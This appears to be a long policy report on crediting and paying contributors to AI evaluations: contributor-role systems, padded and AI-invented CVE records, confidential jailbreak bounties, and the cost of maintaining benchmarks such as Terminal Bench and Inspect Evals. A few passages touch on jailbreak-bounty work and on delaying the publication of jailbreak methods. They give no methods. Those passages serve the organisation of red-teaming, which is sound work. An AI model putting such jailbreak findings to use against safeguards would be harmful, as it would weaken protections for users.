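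A CVE vulnerability record has a number that anyone can look up, and it can name the people involved and their roles, such as finder, analyst or the developer who helped with the fix. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the official record names a finder for fewer than half of the CVEs it examined. Even after a search of companies' advisories, bounty pages and researchers' own write-ups, 47,630 CVEs had no known finder.

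GitHub asks people to accept a credit before it displays their names, so a reporter can't add someone's name without permission. But according to *Never Emitted* (2026), GitHub does not include the credit in its machine-readable CVE records, although all 238 records in the study contained two other optional fields. Contributors should ask where a credit will appear and whether outside databases will copy it.

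### Recording who did what

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) divides scientific work into 14 roles, including software, data curation, validation and writing the first draft. One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. The author who submits the paper usually assigns the roles. *For researchers*, guidance from NISO, the American body that hosts the standard, recommends agreeing on roles in advance and, where possible, letting all contributors confirm their own. Journals can also ask who led and who supported, but this is not part of the standard.

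*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that CRediT appeared in 22.5% of the 2024 papers whose full text was available in one large database. Many journals collect the roles only as a statement at the end of the manuscript, which makes it hard to add up one person's contributions across papers. Hosseini and colleagues also list papers with hundreds of authors as a remaining difficulty.

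All Contributors does a similar job for open-source software. Under its specification, a project publishes a table with each person's name, a link to a page about them and the kinds of work they did, which can include translation or user testing as well as code. Contributions of any size count, and a project that sets a minimum must state it publicly. To record a role, someone asks the All Contributors bot in a comment to add a person. The bot then proposes a change to the table, which takes effect only when the project accepts it. This approval is the main check, because All Contributors' *Notes for Repository Maintainers* encourages contributors to add themselves. Projects can also link each role to the work itself, which would help an employer most, but the specification doesn't require it.

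Neither system fits AI safety testing exactly. CRediT has no role for attacking a safeguard or writing an exam question. Data visualisation researchers have a similar problem. In *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026) asked 21 people to describe who did what on a recent paper, first in their own words and then in CRediT's terms. Many found that common kinds of work, such as design, had no role of their own. Solen and colleagues recommend flexible templates but advise institutions not to make them compulsory, since the statements can cause conflict between co-authors or become a chore.

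### How accurate the records are

Role records can credit people who did too little and leave out people who did a lot. *Beyond Authorship* (Maddi and Teixeira da Silva, 2024) looked for undeserved credit in 81,823 papers from the journal PLOS ONE. In 9.14% of them, at least one author had declared only roles that the study considered too slight for authorship, such as supervision, obtaining funds or supplying materials. The study relied on what authors declared, so it could not detect falsely claimed roles.

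Whether writing questions earns authorship can depend on how the buyer labels the work. A buyer could class it as either "investigation", which covers collecting data, or "resources", and Maddi and Teixeira da Silva accept only the first of these as grounds for authorship.

Surveys give higher figures. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of surveys about specific papers. When surveys asked for an opinion, 26% of researchers said that a co-author had not done enough to be an author. When surveys asked what each co-author had done and compared the answers with medical journals' criteria, the figure was 51%. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated the surveys' methods as poor.

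The layout of a form can also change the answers people give. *Author contributions to ecological publications* cites a survey at one medical journal in which 63% of authors counted as undeserving of authorship when the form used general categories, but only 19% did when it used a checklist of qualifying contributions. People who can see which answers earn authorship may be more likely to give them.

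Missing credit is also common. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) used software to match papers' authors with the accounts that had worked on the papers' code. In 28.6% of papers, at least one person who contributed code was not matched to an author. Some of these contributors may have changed only a single line, and others may be authors whom the software failed to match.

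All Contributors also has gaps. *Which contributions count?* (Young, Trujillo and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,855 projects that used it and found that in more than 90% of them, the table listed fewer people than GitHub's automatic record of activity. But the tables also credited people who did not appear in that record, for work such as ideas and testing. A buyer can get the benefits of both by drafting its list from submission logs and then asking contributors what is missing.

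### A name among nearly a thousand

The nearly 1,000 contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could all become co-authors. Phan and colleagues list question writers separately from organisers, late contributors and auditors, so a reader can tell roughly what each person did, but not how much. Writers average about two and a half public questions each, and someone with one question gets the same credit as someone with 30. Five names appear more than once among the auditors, one of them three times, which could be different people or copying errors.

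An employer who sees a writer's name can conclude that the person wrote at least one question that leading models failed and reviewers accepted. This is some evidence of expertise, but the person's only question may be one of the many whose answers experts dispute. Medical journals have stricter criteria for authorship. Authors must draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version and answer for its accuracy, so someone who only sent in a question would not qualify.

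The organisers asked for a name and affiliation with every submission, which is most of what they would need for a more informative record. Such a record would connect each person to the items accepted and to what happened to those items later. Here are three invented contributors:

| Contributor | Questions accepted | Later confirmed | Later corrected | Later removed | Errors found in other people's questions |
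|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Femi | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

All three would look the same on an author list. An employer with the fuller record would call Femi to write questions and Greta to review them. Femi's record is better evidence of experience than of unusual accuracy, because 12 questions is a small sample. If 85% of all questions survive checking unchanged, an average writer with 12 questions has a 44% chance that at least 11 will survive.

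A correction should not cancel the writer's credit, or writers will resist admitting mistakes. The record could instead note if the writer personally reported the error. For questions the buyer keeps private, the record can show an item number in place of the text.

### Does credit bring in good work?

The effect of credit on how much work people submit is hard to measure, because buyers usually offer credit together with something else. The prizes in Humanity's Last Exam covered only 550 questions, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions earned their writers credit but no prize. But those writers may have hoped for money when they started. Sridhar and Ng saw participation rise when companies published flaws, but the rise may not be due to credit, because published reports also teach newcomers what to look for. A better test would offer two similar groups the same fee, offer only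 one of them public credit, and compare the number of submissions and the share that are valid.

Hacktoberfest shows that a token reward can draw many contributions. The cloud company DigitalOcean has run this month-long event since the early 2010s. It gave a T-shirt to people who made four pull requests (proposed changes) to open-source projects, and people were proud to own one. GitHub's *Hacktoberfest 2017* (2017) reported more than 200,000 accepted pull requests that year.

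In 2020 a popular YouTube video showed viewers how to earn a Hacktoberfest T-shirt with meaningless changes. Some people added useless comments to code, and others added incorrect punctuation to documentation. InfoQ (2020) quoted a maintainer who had closed 11 such pull requests on one project in less than a day. Each had notified 485 people, for a total of more than 5,300 notifications.

Within days, DigitalOcean changed the rules so that contributions counted only if the project had opted in and a maintainer had accepted them. In 2021 it began to ban people who repeatedly sent spam, and it gave the T-shirt less prominence. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, an account based on an interview with the programme's leader, reports that fewer people took part in 2021 but that maintainers saw better work. In 2022 there were 146,891 participants, about a seventh fewer than in 2020. The account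 doesn't give the rate of junk contributions before and after the rule changes, so the evidence for the improvement is maintainers' impressions and the organiser's word.

Some entrants had also set up fake projects and approved their friends' changes. Requiring maintainers to accept a change does not prevent this, but a safety buyer can avoid the problem by deciding for itself what to accept.

### Padded vulnerability records

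A CVE number looks good in a job application or research paper, and *Got a bogus CVE?* explains that anyone can request one without contacting the software's maintainers. *SoK* (2024) examined 339 CVEs from 35 papers on fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of the CVEs, and 11% were invalid. Most of the others were unanswered or still confidential.

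Papers that claimed more CVEs tended to have a smaller share of valid ones. In 18 papers, maintainers had fixed every CVE, but these papers averaged fewer than four each. The other 17 averaged 16, of which about 29% were valid. This does not prove that anyone padded a list on purpose, because fuzzing naturally produces many minor crashes. An unanswered report may also be correct, since one project that ignored reports had not been updated in two years.

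Exaggerated vulnerability records do more harm than trivial pull requests because other websites and automatic scanners repeat them. In 2023 an old curl bug appeared in the US government's database with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. MITRE refused Stenberg's request to reject the record (Stenberg, *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, 2023). The score later fell to 3.3 (*Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs*, 2025). The maintainer of node-ip, a widely used JavaScript package, made the project read-only over another disputed rating and reopened it a week later, after GitHub had lowered the severity (Gooding, *node-ip Maintainer Restores GitHub Repo After Archiving Due to Overblown CVE Rating*, 2024).

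curl and the Linux kernel responded by becoming CVE numbering authorities, which decide whether flaws in their own software get a number. "No more bogus CVEs", Stenberg wrote in *a CVE dispute*, by which time curl had published 57 of its own. But a project with this power can also deny credit for a real flaw, so finders still need an outside appeal. A project could further discourage padding by thanking finders in its release notes and leaving their names out of the CVE record. Honest finders would pay for this, because, as *Never Emitted* points out, the record is often the only lasting trace of work by people without an institution.

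These changes protect only the projects that adopt them. In August 2026 the security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository, and that they had reached the US government's database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The motive is unknown, so the submitters may not have been seeking credit, but employers should not treat a CVE number as proof of a real flaw. The following month the American cybersecurity agency CISA set out a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*), but it is too early to judge the results. AI safety buyers can avoid the problem by giving credit only after triage and stating the severity their reviewers settled on.

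### Credit for confidential work

In dangerous subjects, contributors could best prove their skill with the same details that the buyer most needs to hide. Humanity's Last Exam avoided this conflict by banning questions about weapons of mass destruction, but a biology bounty can't do that. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality terms, participants can show at most that the company selected them, not that they found anything.

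One partial answer is an attestation, a signed statement of what someone achieved that leaves out the method. It might record that a contributor logged 120 hours between March and May and reported two jailbreaks that reviewers confirmed, one of them severe. Figures for the whole group would make the attestation more informative, since two confirmed jailbreaks are more impressive if only four of 60 participants found any. People who found nothing could receive a statement of their hours and the quality of their logs. The buyer should promise the attestation in the contract so it can't withhold one after a dispute, and a bounty platform could keep a copy in case the buyer closes the programme.

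An employer can learn more from a private reference, because someone on the buyer's staff can answer questions about how original and careful the work was. But a reference reaches one employer at a time, and it favours contributors the staff know well. It may also become unavailable when the staff member who would give it changes jobs.

Delayed publication is already normal for software flaws. A CVE number can have "reserved" status, which hides the details until disclosure. A buyer of jailbreaks could similarly publish the finder's name and the date immediately, a summary after the repair, and the method only when it no longer works on any current model. For some biological findings, the method may never be published. Delay also hurts a student looking for work this year more than it hurts an established researcher.

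Public credit carries an extra risk here, because people looking for a dangerous method can use it to find contributors who might have one. Contributors should be free to choose a private attestation instead.

### Credit and fair pay

The main objection to credit is that it can become an excuse for low pay. Suppose a co-authorship takes 50 hours to earn and later raises someone's income by $5,000. That is $100 an hour, but it doesn't help anyone pay this month's rent. People with a salary, savings or family support can wait for the benefit, so even if the credit is worth more than a wage, the buyer ends up with contributors who can afford unpaid work.

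Credit is also a poor substitute for pay when the work is technical. Brown and colleagues found that researchers who more often contributed code had a lower h-index, a measure based on how many frequently cited papers someone has written. This held even among people with similar numbers of papers. The finding is a reason to doubt that future employers will reward this kind of work, though it does not prove that coding harms careers.

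Supporters of credit can reply that removing it would hurt outsiders most. Someone without a university post may have no other public proof of skill, while a professor gains little from one more line on a CV. Solen and colleagues similarly found that contribution statements matter most to younger researchers and people who face bias. This is a good reason to give credit, but it does not justify paying contributors less in exchange. METR, for example, offered acknowledgement on top of a cash bounty.

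Buyers can test their terms by asking whether they would pay the same to someone who wished to remain anonymous. If confidentiality rules out public credit, the fee should be higher to compensate. A project without a budget can reasonably offer credit alone for an hour's work, such as reporting a wrong answer key, but it should find a funder before asking for weeks of work.

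## Paying for maintenance

Most of the payments described so far reward people for something new. Maintenance produces little that is new or that a contributor can show an employer, so it often goes unpaid.

### Why evaluations decay

Before Terminal Bench 2.0 was released, people reviewed its 89 tasks with help from language models and tested them for ways to cheat. Within months of the release, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were open. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that led to repairs in 28 tasks, or 31%. In 16 of these, the instructions and the scoring disagreed. In 12, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a web page. In eight, the limits on memory, disk space or time were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

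Better models expose some of these faults by finding correct solutions that the task's writer did not foresee and the scoring code rejects. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to over 50% after repair. The scores of 19 agents shifted by up to 12 percentage points, though their ranking stayed much the same. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the repairs could therefore mistake the effect of the repairs for an improvement in the agents.

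Tasks that use live websites decay even if nobody edits them. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks agents' answers against the current version of the pages they cite. The same set of answers scored 69% at first, 63% after 20 days and 61% after 30. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, an older set, expired within a year.

Answers also leak into training data, and no repair can undo that. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, partly for this reason. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59% of them (OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). That figure overstates the fault rate for the whole set, because models are more likely to fail faulty problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were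 broken too (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*).

If nobody maintains a suite, its users make their own repairs and their scores stop being comparable. The creators of WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, have not actively maintained it. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one company left out 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were only difficult. Another company made tasks easier, for example by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

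Safety tests have the same problem. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, hidden instructions and false statements by models, and only 39% ran without modification. Some relied on OpenAI's software library without specifying a version, so a major update broke them.

### Why payment by result misses this work

A bounty for errors pays the person who reports a fault, but someone else has to decide whether the report is right, make the repair and check that it hasn't changed what the task measures. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs only loosened the scoring until the symptom disappeared. Bounties also depend on people happening to notice a fault. About half of the faulty Terminal Bench tasks were found only by auditing the whole suite.

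A bounty can also close while errors remain, as the one for Humanity's Last Exam did. Payment per task can leave later maintenance unpaid too. METR's bounty, for example, paid once, for the finished task.

Paying for each repair would cover more of the work but reward careless maintainers over careful ones. Suppose each repair earns $200. A careful maintainer spends two hours pinning the versions of every package a task uses, and earns nothing because nothing breaks for three years. A maintainer who skips this step repairs five breakages and earns $1,000.

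Academic credit does little to correct this. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks whose code ran as supplied were cited more, but those with better coding standards, which make software easier to maintain, were not.

### Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a shared collection of evaluations that run on Inspect, AISI's testing framework. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples, and AISI formally announced it that November in partnership with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Organisations had been building their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the versions without peer review (Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*). Its users include AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. Arcadia Impact has managed the collection under contract to AISI since January 2025.

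Volunteers wrote many of the early additions to the repository described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). They worked for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers, each under one project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before any coding began. Software then tested the code, and people read the logs to check that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. The results also had to come within 5% of the published ones.

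To save money, contributors often made this last comparison on a sample of the questions, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the data. Small samples make the comparison unreliable. If the limit means five percentage points and a model's true score is 50%, a correct version's score will fall outside the limit about a third of the time on 100 random questions.

AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. By September 2025 Arcadia Impact had delivered work worth about £110,000. It then asked for funding to double its capacity from 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff to three, but AISI's contract for September to November, worth £53,000 and now including sales tax, covered only 1.2 staff. Arcadia Impact calculated that this would provide less than two thirds of the engineering time it needed to meet its response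 times.

It raised another $50,000 through the funding site Manifund. Two of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should take over in the long term. The collection was already important to government testing, yet it depended on a three-month contract and an emergency appeal. The lack of maintenance also took up users' time, because those who didn't trust an evaluation's code had to check it themselves.

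By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers had decided they could not go on keeping them all in one package. Evaluations that need different versions of the same software conflict with each other, and thorough checks on every submission put contributors off (Inspect Evals' *About the Register*). Since 8 May, contributors have had to keep the code for new evaluations in their own repositories and register a link to one exact version of it.

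Software checks that the link works, and an AI model checks whether the code matches its description and is safe to run. Authors can appeal to the maintainers, who can overrule the model (Inspect Evals). The old quality standards are now optional for new evaluations. Repairs to existing evaluations still need tests and a human review, which usually comes within a couple of days. Contributors may use AI to write code, but they must check it themselves and write their own replies to human reviewers (Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*).

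The register reduces the central team's work by leaving maintenance to each author. A link to an exact version prevents unannounced changes, but someone still has to repair the evaluation when an outside service changes. An author who has moved to another job has little reason to do that. It is too early to tell how many registered evaluations their authors will maintain.

Even if an evaluation's code still works, a new run can't show whether an old score was right. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 evaluations in the main collection and found that 110 lacked the evidence needed to reconstruct a published result. Often the missing evidence was the models' original answers or a record of how a judge had scored them.

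### How open-source maintainers are paid

Other open-source projects have tried at least six ways of paying for this kind of work.

| Form of payment | Example | Sums | What the maintainer must do | What the payer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | GitHub Sponsors | Often tiers such as $5 or $50 a month | Provide any perks promised | Usually nothing |
| Subscriptions | Tidelift | A share of companies' fees | Follow agreed security and licensing practices | Whether the practices are in place |
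| Public commissions | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | €1 million for the GNOME desktop in 2023 | Complete agreed work | Milestones |
| Pooled industry funds | Alpha-Omega | $5 million from Microsoft and Google at its start in 2022 | Improve security as agreed in a grant | Progress reports |
| Bounties on single issues | Bountysource | About $75 per bounty on average | Resolve one issue | Whether the issue is resolved |
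| Payment after the fact | Optimism, a cryptocurrency network | 30 million of its tokens for 501 projects in early 2024 | Show that past work was useful | Voters' judgement |

Researchers have studied donations most directly. By March 2026, 49,148 people had signed up to receive money through GitHub Sponsors, more than three times as many as in June 2022 (*Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026)). This figure includes people with no sponsors. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) reports that GitHub at first matched up to $5,000 of donations in a developer's first year. It also cites earlier evidence that projects resolved issues faster for a short time after receiving donations.

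The effect of sponsorship on developers' activity seems to fade. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found a short-term rise in sponsored developers' code changes, but longer-term data showed a slight slowdown after the first sponsorship. A developer's earlier activity explained more than 80% of the variation. *My GitHub Sponsors profile is live!* (2024) found that developers proposed more changes in the week they advertised for sponsors than in the week before, but the difference was negligible. Developers may advertise when they are already busy, so the prospect of money may not have caused this small rise.

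These results don't rule out an effect from larger payments. Someone might be able to give up other paid work to maintain software for $5,000 a month, but not for $50.

Tidelift tied payment to specific duties, such as protecting accounts with two-factor authentication and having a process for security reports. In its 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. The survey is weak evidence that payment caused the difference, because Tidelift sold this service and well-run projects may find it easier to attract money.

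Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and Alpha-Omega pay enough for professional work. The agency commissions specific improvements, and its fellowship pays individual maintainers for a fixed period. Alpha-Omega's early grants included $300,000 for security work on Node.js. Progress reports can show that a project finished the agreed work, but to measure the effect of the money, a funder would have to compare the project with similar ones that received none. A funder with more good applicants than money could choose among them by lottery, then compare the repair times of funded and unfunded projects a year later.

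Zhou and colleagues (2020) studied 5,445 Bountysource bounties on single issues, worth $406,425 in total. Issues were more likely to be resolved if the bounty came early and the project used bounties often. The size of the bounty mattered most in projects that had never used one before. These associations may not be causal, because people may put bounties on issues that already interest developers. Such bounties suit clearly defined repairs, but they don't pay anyone to monitor the software for new faults.

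Payment after the fact avoids funding work that turns out to be useless, but maintainers have to support themselves until the decision and may then earn nothing, as with a bounty. Voters may also overlook maintenance, because a broken suite is more noticeable than a working one.

### What a funder can check

Response time is easy to measure from public records. Arcadia Impact aims to answer proposed changes and bug reports within three days, and to fix most bugs in that time. But a maintainer can meet a target for first responses by sending everyone a stock acknowledgement.

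Time to repair is a better measure, provided that a report counts as open until someone other than the maintainer confirms the repair or the maintainer gives a written reason for rejecting the report. The funder should look at the oldest serious report as well as the median time, because a maintainer who repairs nine faults in two days each and ignores a tenth for 200 days still has a median of two days. The funder can also report a few faults it already knows about, as buyers of ratings do with gold questions.

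For test tasks, the simplest regular check is to rerun the reference solutions, which should always pass. Buchanan and colleagues report that this check caught every fault in Terminal Bench caused by outside changes. It costs little, and maintainers can't easily pass it with busywork, although they could cheat by loosening the scoring. The check also misses scoring code that accepts the reference solution but rejects other correct ones.

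Releases matter if they keep scores comparable. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) sets out a useful policy for a suite of web tasks. The suite's developers commit to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals, recording every change as a new version, and keeping the old versions. A funder can verify each of these commitments. Setting a target for the number of releases would encourage developers to publish releases without meaningful changes.

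Audits are meant to find faults that routine checks miss. Suppose an outside auditor re-examines ten tasks chosen at random from 100 and recognises every fault. If 20 of the 100 tasks are faulty, the audit has a 90% chance of finding at least one, but if only five are faulty, the chance is 42%. A small audit can therefore expose serious neglect but can't rank good maintainers. The auditor could also choose a few published scores and ask the maintainer to reconstruct them from stored records, which would address the problem that Qin and Tong found.

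AI can make audits cheaper, but a person still has to review the results. The AI-assisted audit of Terminal Bench flagged about 20 of the 28 tasks that eventually needed repair, along with about 15 that did not. Its findings had helped to decide which tasks to repair, so it may be less accurate on other benchmarks.

Counts of code changes are a poor basis for payment because a maintainer can split one repair into ten changes, while good maintenance often removes code or prevents the need for a repair. Download counts are also a poor basis because they don't measure how many users rely on a suite. A suite that one laboratory's automatic tests download 200 times a day records 73,000 downloads a year from that laboratory alone, while a confidential biology suite that three government institutes rely on may have almost none. Downloads don't show that a suite is maintained either, since people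 keep using unmaintained suites such as WebVoyager.

### A yearly budget for 100 tasks

Suppose a funder wants to maintain a suite of 100 programming tasks. Every figure in this example is an assumption, including the rate of $100 an hour for all skilled work.

| Item | Assumed amount | Assumed yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 30 tasks, 6 hours each | $18,000 |
| Reviewing reports and proposed changes | 150, at 1.5 hours each | $22,500 |
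| Monthly rerun of reference solutions | 12, at 5 hours each | $6,000 |
| Preparing releases | 2, at 20 hours each | $4,000 |
| Running models on each release | 2 releases × 5 models × 100 tasks × 3 attempts × $2 | $6,000 |
| Outside audit | 20 tasks, 4 hours each | $8,000 |
| Reserve for error bounties | 30, at $250 each | $7,500 |
| **Total** | | **$72,000** |

The assumed number of repairs is close to the share of Terminal Bench tasks that needed one. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a large comparison of agents that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, an average close to the $2 per attempt used here. Long tasks on the best models can cost far more, though.

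At METR's base rate, 100 ten-hour tasks would cost $300,000 to commission, so a year of maintenance would cost about a quarter as much as the suite itself. A funder who plans to use the suite for four years should expect to spend almost as much on maintaining it as on buying it.

Reviewing is the largest item and the one most likely to grow. If AI tools double the number of reports, the total rises to $94,500. Using AI to halve the time each repair takes would save only $9,000. The budget leaves out replacements for tasks whose answers leak. Ten new tasks at $3,000 each would add $30,000.

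The maintainer should not keep any unspent bounty money, because that would reward rejecting valid reports. The funder could put it towards a larger audit instead. Someone other than the maintainer should decide disputed bounties, since each valid report may reveal the maintainer's mistake.

### Employed maintainers or dispersed funding

The work in this budget, apart from the audit, takes 505 hours a year, about a quarter of a full-time job, so one employee could look after four such suites. A salaried employee can prevent faults without losing income and learns how each suite works. They can also respond quickly to users who need help, and Arcadia Impact sometimes receives requests that need an answer within about 24 hours. Work that affects a whole collection, such as moving it to a new version of shared software, also needs someone with overall responsibility.

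Employment also concentrates risk. If the maintainer leaves or the employer cuts the budget, maintenance of all the suites suffers at once. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can become a single point of failure and spread its errors to everyone who uses it. An employer that also develops AI models would have a conflict of interest, because it could influence which faults get fixed first in tests of its own models.

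Dispersed funding makes it easier to pay specialists, such as a biologist who corrects an answer key for two days a year, and the work can continue if one funder withdraws. But maintainers have to apply and report to each funder separately. If ten funders each give $7,200 and require ten hours of paperwork, the maintainer of the invented suite spends 100 hours a year on paperwork, worth $10,000 at the assumed rate. Each funder may also expect another to pay for the dull work that benefits everyone.

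The case for employing a maintainer is stronger for a suite that several institutions use, because most of the work is regular and someone has to be available. The institutions could split the salary under contracts that end in different years, so one budget cut would not stop the work, and pay specialists by the hour for repairs the maintainer doesn't know how to make.
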